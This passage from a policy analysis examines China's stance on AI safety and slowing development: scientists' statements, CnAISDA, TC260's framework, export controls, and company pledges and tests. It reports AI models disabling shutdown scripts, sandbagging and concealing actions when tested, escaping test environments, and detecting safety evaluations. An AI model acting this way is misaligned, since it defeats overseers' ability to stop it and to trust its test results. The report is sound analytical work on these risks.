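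The signatories also wanted an international system that would eventually "prevent the development" of models that could cause a global catastrophe. But they wrote only that states "could" require expert approval, which is weaker than recommending it, and they left the thresholds for later work.

In London the request became narrower and more urgent. The signatories warned that within a year terrorists and criminals with few resources would gain some of the hacking abilities that only states used to have. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of ability that would trigger testing and delayed release, and to put this in a "legal compact" instead of relying on voluntary promises. A developer could meet all of these requests without slowing its training. The full text, in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), mentions loss of control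 only as a future danger and treats the hacking problem as a warning of it.

Nevertheless, the London request would probably hold back Chinese companies more than their American rivals. The signatories thought delays especially important for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, while American companies keep most of their strongest models closed. Yao and Zhang signed the request anyway, which is some evidence that they weren't simply promoting Chinese industry.

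These texts don't call for a pause, but that is poor evidence that Chinese participants blocked such a call. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute published the best-known pause letter in 2023, signed the much milder Oxford statement. Joint statements contain only what every signatory can accept, so they probably understate what the most worried signatories want.

### Five leading voices

Yao has the most scientific prestige of the five. He won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, after three decades at American universities, and returned to China in 2004. Xi has publicly praised his work. Singer and colleagues report that at the 2024 World AI Conference, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." In July 2026 he named misuse, loss of control over long tasks and "cognitive erosion"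 as the main risks of frontier AI. Yao also heads Tsinghua's College of AI, and graduates of his undergraduate programme have founded some of China's leading AI start-ups. A slowdown would hold back many of the people he is training, and he has called for shifting effort towards safety research more often than for a halt.

Zeng has gone furthest in calling for slower AI development. He signed the 2023 letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That year he told the UN Security Council that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", according to MIRI. The pause would have suited China, since no Chinese company had a model as good as GPT-4 and the limit would have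 stopped OpenAI first. But Zeng has repeated his warnings as Chinese models have improved. In April 2026 he told a panel with Senator Sanders that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough.

Xue spoke on the same panel, but about institutions, and called existing international agreements on AI "fragmented". He has chaired an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology. He and Yao also co-authored a paper in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control" and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In July 2024 he led the drafting of a Chinese report that described AI safety as a global public good, meaning that governments should pay for safety tools and share them widely. The Venice statement used the same phrase as its title two months later, which suggests that ideas in these dialogues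 move both into and out of China.

Fu brings diplomatic rank. She wrote in February 2025 that few people could see much promise in scientific cooperation while geopolitical tensions lasted, but urged the leading AI powers to make room for work on catastrophic risks. She also disagreed publicly with Bengio, who fears that publishing powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Fu argued that openness makes faults easier to find, even if it also makes misuse easier. Her view matches Chinese commercial interests more closely than the London statement does. Zhang is better known as an organiser, but his signature on all five statements matters because he used to run a large Chinese AI company.

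All five have therefore endorsed a ban on developing certain systems, through the Beijing statement. Zeng made a stronger commitment by signing the pause letter, because the pause it proposed would have stopped training before anyone had shown that a particular model was dangerous.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) gave these experts an organisation that could meet foreign governments' AI safety institutes. Britain and the United States had announced the first such institutes at Bletchley, which encouraged several Chinese experts to want one for China. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people for their 2025 study, describe months of rumours and rival bids, with would-be institutes appearing in Beijing and Shanghai.

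The result was a network of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose among them. Its founding members include Tsinghua, Peking University and Shanghai AI Lab, along with two research bodies linked to the industry ministry. One of the two, the China Center for Information Industry Development, had done little work on AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent the development side.

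CnAISDA can host meetings, exchange methods with foreign institutes and advise the government. In mid-2025 it did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget, whereas Britain's institute was founded with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. Some of CnAISDA's members test models, but the association doesn't, and it has no evident power to make a company delay a release. An agreement with CnAISDA to slow training would therefore have little effect unless a ministry enforced it.

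The association's official standing is also vague. Fu said it was "established with government support", but Singer and colleagues couldn't determine which part of the government had supported it. They thought it might have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. By July 2026 the wording was stronger. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), an account of a closed meeting with more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants, describes CnAISDA as "representing China" in exchanges with safety institutes abroad. That probably means CnAISDA has permission to talk, since organisations in Beijing do not casually claim to represent the country, but it doesn't mean that CnAISDA can negotiate.

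A document from CnAISDA's launch shows what this semi-official group was willing to propose. In the Beijing statement, the scientists wanted governments to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Eleven months later, CnAISDA wanted the world to be "able to curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". The Chinese version of its document is even closer to the scientists' wording, because it uses the word for distribution where the English has "proliferation". But CnAISDA's document omits the registration of training runs, which the scientists had proposed as the way to get those levers.

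The two versions also differ on what should happen when AI systems may pose catastrophic or existential risks. In English, CnAISDA proposes "early warning thresholds" for such systems, but the Chinese version proposes only early warning, without mentioning thresholds. This matters for a slowdown because a threshold can trigger a halt, whereas a warning alone doesn't require anyone to stop. The difference may be a translator's choice, but foreigners who read only the English version would think the proposal is firmer than it is in Chinese.

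### From scientific papers to party documents

*China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) traces concern about AI safety from Chinese laboratories towards the party leadership, starting around 2020. In 2021 Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on AI that could improve itself until it far surpassed people. Gao and his co-authors expected the result to be catastrophic unless sufficient countermeasures were taken. Gao was the only scientist who had by then led a Politburo study session on AI, so he was well placed to be heard.

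That September the science ministry's expert committee, chaired by Xue, issued ethical norms that called for AI to remain "always under human control". China's first AI regulations, which followed over the next year, dealt mainly with online content and did not include the idea. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought the scientists a much larger audience. In October 2023 Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative included almost the same phrase about human control, and he used it again in Shanghai in 2026.

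The strongest evidence in Sheehan's account comes from the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years. In July 2024 the plenum called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The clause appears in a passage on public safety, near food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster relief, while the party covered AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan concludes from this placement that the leaders had large-scale threats in mind.

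He is less sure which threats are meant. An official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, but not loss of control. A later article in the party's newspaper called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable, which is closer to what the scientists had said. Singer and colleagues also cite a Politburo study session in April 2025, whose official summary called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xi asked for the same measures in Shanghai.

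The order of events makes influence plausible but doesn't prove it. No published record shows an official changing a text because of Gao's paper or an IDAIS statement. ChatGPT could have alarmed the scientists and the party separately, and officials had already called for "controllable" AI for years, by which they meant national control of the technology. The link through Xue is the strongest, because he chaired the committee that published the phrase about human control before Xi adopted it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, says more broadly that unofficial dialogues "have informed" later official negotiations. That could mean anything from supplying a phrase to changing a government's position.

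If the scientists did influence the party, they had much more influence on managing risk than on limiting development. Their ideas about monitoring, early warning and human control reached the top leadership, but the plenum's short clause on AI doesn't mention registering training runs, expert approval before further training or a fixed share of budgets for safety. Party leaders may have chosen the ideas that didn't threaten growth. Sheehan notes that Chinese policy advisers often repeat an old party line that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

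Some state experts also are not convinced that loss of control is urgent. A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. An official who accepts that ranking has little reason to support a slowdown soon, even if he worries about the long run.

### More safety research

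Chinese researchers are also publishing more on these risks. By Concordia AI's count, the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. For the 2024 edition of its count, Concordia AI included papers and preprints with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. Concordia AI found strong work on making models robust, more testing for dangers such as power-seeking and help with biological weapons, and relatively little work on interpreting frontier models.

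The growth in safety research is harder to dismiss than a speech, because research takes time and computing power. But it may not mean that safety has become a higher priority. If all Chinese AI research had also grown by 60%, the share devoted to safety would not have changed. Safety research could also prepare a country for a slowdown by giving it the tools to check dangerous models, or make a slowdown seem unnecessary by raising hopes that fast development can be kept safe.

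More papers haven't yet made models safer in every respect. Concordia AI's monitoring report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. A government that took this stagnation seriously would have a reason to slow down, or at least to wait for the research to catch up.

### Were they chosen for foreign audiences?

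A sceptic could say that Beijing sends its most worried scientists abroad because foreigners like to hear them. CnAISDA gives this view some support. Its website appeared only in English in 2025, and Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to gain a role in international discussions. They also describe its approach as a minority position in Chinese policy circles, which remain focused on growth.

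The dialogues have a second bias, unrelated to Beijing, because their organisers want to reduce extreme risks and so invite people who believe those risks are real. At the 2024 World AI Conference, Gao described human-level AI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou wanted research to shift urgently towards safety. The joint statements don't show this disagreement. The few dozen Chinese signatories aren't a representative sample of the country's AI researchers, and several signed more than once, so the five statements provide much less evidence than five independent ones would.

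The best reply to the sceptic is that these people are also active within China. Yao gave his starkest warning in Shanghai. Zeng sits on a national committee that helps shape AI governance policy, and he chairs the meetings of a World Internet Conference (2026) programme that is preparing a report on frontier AI risk. Zhou took part in the Shanghai dialogue and now leads a group whose vice-chairs come from state bodies, including the national cyber-emergency centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting, in March 2026.

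These roles matter more in China than they might in the United States. Sheehan observes that American technology executives often dominate public debate on AI policy, while Chinese business leaders are less able or willing to do so, and academics fill many of the government's advisory bodies. If Beijing also asks these scientists to help write its policies, it is unlikely to have picked them only for show.

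Still, an adviser can influence testing without influencing the pace of development. The government might welcome Zhou's help with evaluations and ignore Zeng's signature on a pause letter. It has let both men keep prominent positions, which suggests that Chinese scientists can support even a pause without ending their careers. A government firmly opposed to any slowdown would have some reason to discourage such talk, but it could also tolerate a few signatures on foreign letters. A call by Yao or Xue for a limit on Chinese training runs, published in the party's own newspaper, would be much stronger evidence that the government is open to a slowdown, since editors there would be unlikely to print it without approval from above.

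## What Chinese law and technical standards require of developers

China's AI rules delayed products in 2023 and could do so again, but they don't limit how large a model a company may train or how soon it may start training the next one. Most duties begin when a company offers a model to the Chinese public. Officials have addressed the more extreme dangers, such as self-improving AI, mainly in nonbinding technical guidance.

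### What a public service must pass

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with other agencies in 2023. They apply when a company provides a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. A company may have to pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch. Afterwards it must control content, protect users and label AI-generated material.

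The Measures also cover how providers handle and label training data, and regulators may inspect both the data and the algorithms. But China has no equivalent of the independent evaluators that Amodei wants to place inside laboratories during training.

According to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking on the ChinaTalk podcast *China's Mythos Moment*, a company runs a long series of tests, sends the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and gives officials accounts so they can question the model themselves. Companies haven't had to hand over the model's weights. Sheehan says companies spend the overwhelming majority of their compliance time on political and social content, because the tests exist mainly to extend China's censorship system to AI.

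In 2023, Sheehan says, companies held back releases for three to six months while regulators wrote the Measures and worked through the first approvals. Those approvals were in effect licences, though they have since become more like registration. Chinese companies were then trying to catch up with ChatGPT, so Beijing accepted a commercial cost to keep control of what chatbots told the public. This is good evidence that Beijing will delay AI products over a danger it takes seriously, but it doesn't show that Beijing sees loss of control as such a danger. Companies could also keep training models while they waited for approval to release them.

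Several kinds of system fall outside the Measures:

- models that a company uses only internally
- research models that nobody offers to the public
- services offered only to customers abroad
- possibly, open-weight models that a company publishes without running a service

The last exception is uncertain because, according to Zhao, releasing weights may not clearly count as providing a service. A company that also runs the model in a public app must follow the Measures for the app, but by then anyone may have downloaded the weights. Chinese legal and industry experts, including staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek, wrote in *Science* that exempting research and open-sourcing helps innovation. According to AI Safety in China, they also suggested more caution with frontier models because of "extreme risks" from misuse.

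### Binding changes since 2023

China revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 and added an article on AI. Article 20 commits the state to support AI research and the supply of data and computing power, and to improve risk monitoring and safety oversight. It appears in a chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, and AI Safety in China notes that the article creates no new obligations for developers.

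A separate set of measures from 2025 requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* points out that they don't have to tell the public. The reporting duty could still help the US-China incident channel, because the Chinese government has to know about an accident before it can warn the US.

Regulators have been most active on AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that named "operational loss of control" as a risk. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that the policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Under the policy, users should also keep the final say over decisions. Policies of this kind often leave penalties to other rules. But China has begun drafting a mandatory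 national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI said would be the world's first.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260, which sets China's cybersecurity standards under the CAC's guidance, published the third version of its AI safety framework on 14 September 2026, the day the Foreign Ministry answered Amodei. The official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), presents the new version as a response to new trends in AI and new challenges in governing it.

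TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate. It calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can foresee and control. This comes closer than Xi's Shanghai speech to treating the pace of progress as a danger. But the framework also makes innovation and development the "first priority", and preventing risk the starting point and goal of governance. It calls for research into common rules for catastrophic AI risks but does not suggest a limit on training.

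The framework describes three kinds of misbehaviour that the industry has reported. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after users told them to shut down. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Models have also exploited flaws in test environments to break out and enter real systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour raises doubts about whether people can interrupt a model and whether its test results are reliable.

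Earlier versions of the framework also covered loss of control, but more speculatively. TC260 wrote the first, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces how the warning has developed since.

| Version | Loss of control | Other emphasis |
|---|---|---|
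| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might gain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | Flaws in AI systems and dangers in how people use them |
| 2.0, September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle | Jobs, open-source misuse and risks at every stage of a system's life |
| 3.0, September 2026 | Models have already resisted shutdown, deceived testers and escaped tests; AI may speed up its own progress | Agents, robots and automated cyberattacks |

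Over two years the committee shifted its focus from what future AI might do to problems seen in existing models. The proposed remedies have developed more slowly. The Carnegie Endowment found the 2025 version's answer to open-source risks unsatisfying because it only called for better assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to another. By Zhao's account, the 2026 version calls for developers to validate safety during training but gives independent evaluators no legal right to be present.

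Wang Zhiwei, who works at a CAC technical centre, also acknowledged that China still lacked adequate routine, professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes him and a researcher who said the planned remedy would combine company self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. An outside check during training would be a considerable step towards controlling development if someone could act on a bad result.

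The framework's idea of safety is also broader than most American ones. It classes foreign export controls that cut off chips and software as a risk inherent in AI, alongside unreliable models and poisoned data. In a comparison of the framework's versions, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* notes that the framework also covers threats to state ideology and a right not to be forced to take sides between countries. A Chinese negotiator could therefore cite this safety framework when asking for American chips.

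Guidance can become law. OhmyNews describes a chain from the framework to national standards, then to rules for each industry, and finally to company practice. The mandatory standard on agents may be an early example. However, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which covers the 2025 version, the CAC did not rush into further binding law after its generative AI rules and instead kept its influence through these yearly updates.

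### What to do in an emergency

In September 2025 TC260 issued guidelines on responding to AI emergencies. They cover harmful content, damaged or leaked data, and cyberattacks such as tampering with a model. A company grades each incident on a four-level scale, based on the importance of the service or data affected, the business loss and the harm to society. One example at the top level is AI misinformation widespread enough to threaten national security.

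The company is supposed to prepare a response team, run drills and monitor its systems in real time. When something goes wrong, it should contain the damage, if necessary by suspending the service or retraining the model, and report significant incidents to regulators. The guidelines would be useful if a chatbot began leaking medical records but less so if a model copied itself out of a laboratory, because they are written for service providers and, according to AI Safety in China, never mention loss of control.

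Experts close to the same regulator have proposed going further. In November 2025, a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, proposed international emergency procedures for when someone identifies a catastrophic risk. Concordia AI reports that these included suspending risky experiments and withdrawing models from use. Suspending an experiment can mean halting a training run, which the TC260 guidelines don't provide for. However, the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI, which suggests that the idea had little political backing.

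### A national AI law

China doesn't have a comprehensive AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for one in 2023, but the legislature's later plans were vaguer, and by late 2025 the law no longer seemed urgent. Two groups of scholars have published model laws. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led one group, and Zhang Linghan drafted the other group's proposal. Zhou and Zhang also contributed to the *Science* article.

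Zhou has proposed the clearest legal basis for a halt. In an essay that Concordia AI summarised, he argued that the State Council should be able to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI systems. He cited scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival, and wanted strict conditions to prevent abuse of the power. He would add this "safety valve" after China passes a general law covering AI from design and training to retirement. His call for explicit authority suggests that existing law doesn't clearly provide it.

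Zhou acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive law. Official interest has since revived somewhat. The Straits Times reported that Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's AI coordinator, said at a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. Research can precede a bill by years, and Sun did not say whether the law would let anyone stop a training run. If the government adopted Zhou's safety valve in its own draft, that would be much stronger evidence of willingness to slow down than any of the speeches, because it would affect Chinese companies first.

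### Export controls on Chinese AI

In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had met Chinese AI companies to discuss restricting exports of advanced models. They also discussed treating the theft or leak of AI technology as a national security offence and restricting funding for AI start-ups, according to RANE's *China Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). The US government had blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's most capable models the month before, so the Chinese government may partly have been responding in kind.

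On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry published a draft proposing 40 additions to China's list of controlled technologies, 14 to be banned from export and 26 to require a licence. The ministries allowed a month for comments but required companies to register such exports immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for requiring registration before a list was final, and suggests that Beijing wanted better data before deciding what to license.

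A frontier model would need a licence if it met any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, to train it
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights
- it ranks in the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance, use or training efficiency

The training compute threshold is the same as the one in a 2023 order by President Biden and in California's frontier AI law. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached it. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in training, so a Chinese company could use five times as much compute before crossing the threshold. Only four Chinese models had more than two trillion parameters.

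A joint cap on training would need a number like this, and it helps a little that both countries have now used the same one. But Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 10²⁶ operations, and a cap there would favour China for now. Beijing's use of the threshold for exports is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a limit that hurt both sides.

The ministries proposed banning the export of AI that is highly successful at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping test environments and copying itself. The scientists at the 2024 Beijing dialogue wanted nobody to build systems like these, but the proposed ban would still let a Chinese company develop one and use it in China.

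Most of the other items protect Chinese technology or state secrets. They include chip designs, the technology for computing clusters with more than 10,000 AI processors, and models trained on sensitive data. A company would also need a licence to transfer control of listed technology to a foreign owner. Chinese regulators had already reversed Meta's purchase of Manus, an agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. ChinaTalk separates the controls that protect intellectual property from those that protect state security, but notes that Xi treats the two as connected. On balance, the draft is more about competition and secrecy than about preventing accidents.

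The controls probably wouldn't slow Chinese developers much either. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models online without a licence. Companies that publish a model's weights would get an "automatic" licence. A ministry spokesperson suggested this would be immediate, but Colville notes that automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. Concordia AI also concluded that the controls would not end the release of open-weight models.

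The draft may have sped up some releases. It exempts technology that is already public, which ChinaTalk says gives developers an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final. A developer could also keep a model just below the threshold of two trillion parameters. Still, the ministries would gain a way to delay open releases. Thorbecke writes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the outflow of open models. Blocking a release would reduce the danger that terrorists or criminals abroad obtain a powerful model, but it wouldn't prevent the developer from training a stronger one.

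### A model that never leaves the company

Chinese AI rules barely cover models that a company uses internally to develop its next model, which is the case that worries people who fear an intelligence explosion. Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a model on 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the export threshold, and never offers it to the public. Its engineers use it to write code and design experiments for the next model.

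The Interim Measures don't apply while the company is training the model, because there is no public service, so the company has no duty under them to file or to let the CAC inspect its data. Under TC260's framework, the company should check the model's safety during training, but it decides for itself whether to continue if the checks go badly. General laws on data and cybersecurity still apply, though they weren't written for deciding whether a model is too capable.

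If the model escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers, its developer would have to report any serious breach to the authorities, who could investigate. The emergency guidelines would recommend containing the damage. Neither rule requires the developer to stop training until someone understands what happened. If the model merely hid its abilities from the engineers testing it, there might be no cybersecurity incident to report.

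If the company wanted to transfer the model abroad, the October draft of the export controls would require it to register and later obtain a licence. According to ChinaTalk, the registration form may also be meant to cover code shared within a corporate group, so having a foreign research office could trigger the rules. The draft would forbid the transfer if the model was good enough at hacking and at copying itself. The company could avoid these controls by keeping the model in Hangzhou.

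If the developer eventually put the model in a public app, the CAC could test it and delay the launch. By then, the developer might have used the model for a year to help build its successor. The law would not have restricted that internal use, which most affects the pace of development.

The Chinese government could probably stop the company anyway. It can summon executives, and it was willing to undo the sale of Manus after a security review. But it would first have to know what the company was doing, and no rule described here requires the company to register a large training run. The scientists in Beijing asked for such a requirement in 2024. A government preparing for a slowdown would want a register early, because without one it could not tell whether its own companies were complying.

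### Rules for censorship or for frontier risk?

Much of the evidence supports the sceptical view that all these requirements exist to control what people read. This evidence includes Sheehan's description of the filing process and a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state think tank that ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority. Concordia AI says CAICT found that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

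Sheehan nevertheless thinks China could adapt faster than the United States did after Mythos. American officials spent months working out which agency was in charge, whereas Chinese companies already know where to send their test results. The CAC has already made MiniMax add safeguards against generating malicious code, and Sheehan expects it to add cyber tests to the existing ones. If a Chinese model suddenly matched Mythos, he thinks the government would first use it to repair its own systems, then share it with selected companies, and only later allow a wide release.

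China has some technical capacity to test models for dangerous capabilities. In 2025, CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and CAICT rated two of the models high-risk. A regulator could make a test like that a condition of release fairly quickly. Testing whether a model was hiding its abilities would be harder, especially for officials who can question it but can't examine its weights. An examiner may not notice that a model is deliberately failing a test, whereas a censor can usually recognise a forbidden answer on sight.

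A major security incident is the one event that might change Beijing's approach to open-weight releases, according to *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, a Trivium China podcast with Kendra Schaefer. The podcast compares such an incident to COVID-19, when China's instinct was to close itself off rather than share what had happened. Beijing might therefore restrict its own companies very quickly after an accident while telling other governments little, which would make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate even if China and the United States both wanted one.

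China could probably adapt its system within months to slow model releases. To slow training, regulators would need new powers, including the authority to require reports of large runs and to suspend them. The mandatory standard on agents will be an early sign of which way regulators are heading. It will apply to the model in Hangzhou only if it covers agents that companies use in their own research, not just products sold to customers.

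## How Chinese AI companies behave

Chinese law mostly lets developers decide whether to keep training a dangerous model, so their voluntary conduct is useful evidence of how much delay they would accept. Their clearest act of restraint so far was a small one in August 2026, when the Beijing company Z.ai held back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model had become unexpectedly good at hacking. Z.ai kept selling access to the model in the meantime. No Chinese company appears to have announced a pause in training for safety reasons.

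### Pledges and what came of them

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were separate from the ministers' statement that China did not sign. Each company promised to publish a plan setting the level of risk it would consider intolerable and explaining how it would keep its models below that level. If it couldn't, it would not develop or release the model, which amounts to a conditional pause. Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai abroad, was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later.

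The plans were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. By late 2025, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which also described compliance elsewhere as patchy. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies worldwide with such plans, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

Publishing a plan is also a fairly weak requirement. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the existing plans and gave every company less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many plans used words like "severe" without a measurable condition, which makes it hard to show that a company has exceeded its own limit. The Chinese signatories missed the deadline for publishing a plan, but many of the companies that met it published plans that would rarely force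 them to stop.

Z.ai has since done part of what it promised in Seoul. After noticing a dangerous ability in GLM-5.3, it delayed releasing the weights and added safeguards. But the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, lists more than a dozen capability scores and no safety results. It also doesn't state what level of hacking ability would lead Z.ai to keep a model's weights private.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed domestic commitments that closely resemble the Seoul ones. An industry alliance within CAICT, the state think tank that tests AI models, organised the pledges. Chinese companies have good reason to sign what such a body proposes, whatever they think about the risks, so the signatures are weak evidence of concern.

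CnAISDA, the network of Chinese safety institutions, hosted a second round of commitments in Shanghai in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek and some other important companies did not take part. When signing is the easy choice, a company's absence is slightly more informative than its signature would be. DeepSeek might have disliked the new wording or seen no point in making much the same promise twice.

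### What safety tests have found

Concordia AI tests models itself instead of relying on what developers publish. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers Chinese and foreign models in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Each model receives a Risk Index in each area, which depends on more than the model's ability. In the 2025 results, reported in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models were among the most capable but had consistently low risk scores, presumably because their safeguards worked better.

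Concordia AI also tracks the highest risk score that any model has reached so far. Over a year, that record rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The record can't fall even if most developers become more careful, so it describes the worst models rather than typical ones. Cyberattack scores for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models rose early and then declined, which suggests that some Chinese developers were improving their safeguards against hacking.

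The increase has been much steeper since then. In August 2026 Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The company had launched a second version of the platform a few weeks earlier, so a change in method may explain part of the increase.

CAICT has begun to look for some of the same dangers. According to Concordia AI, it added a "frontier safety" category to its benchmark in February 2026, with tests for deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. The wider programme also tests AI smartphones and platforms for developing models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A developer gives up little by taking part unless a bad result delays its product.

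Good safety test results can also be misleading. Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, put models into fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. It found that several Chinese models could tell they were being tested and changed their behaviour, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on this "evaluation awareness". A developer could test such a model in good faith, find nothing wrong and release a dangerous product.

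Some AI companies outside China also have weak safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, America's xAI and France's Mistral, which came last.

### Shanghai's red line

In July 2025, Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published the Chinese framework that comes closest to requiring a pause. It places models in one of three zones based on test results. A developer may release a model in the green zone and keep monitoring it. If a model crosses the "yellow line", which serves as an early warning, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control its release. If it crosses the "red line", the developer should suspend development, release or both.

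The two organisations then tested Chinese and foreign models for seven dangers, including self-replication, deception and AI research without human control. According to AI Frontiers, they used evaluation software from Britain's AI safety institute. Every recent model fell in the green or yellow zone. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the laboratory's analysis in February with more detailed tests in five areas, including cyberattacks and persuasion.

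The laboratory bases this work on the "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety and capability should rise together, like a 45-degree line on a graph. Taken literally, the rule would require a slowdown whenever safety fell behind. Early 2026 looks like such a case, because capability kept rising while, according to Concordia AI, safety against loss of control stagnated.

A commercial developer would find the rule much harder to follow. Shanghai AI Laboratory doesn't depend on selling a chatbot, and publishing research on risk is part of its job. It loses nothing when a company's model it tests lands in the red zone. If Moonshot or Z.ai put one of its own models there, it would have to withhold a product meant to fund the next one while its competitors carried on. The laboratory can't order any of these companies to stop. Its framework is good evidence that Chinese researchers are willing to write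 a rule for pausing, but no company has yet had to obey it.

### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and promised to release the weights two weeks later, after more safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quoted an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory "publicly justifying a delayed open release of model weights with safety considerations". According to the same article, Z.ai said it had added protections that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks.

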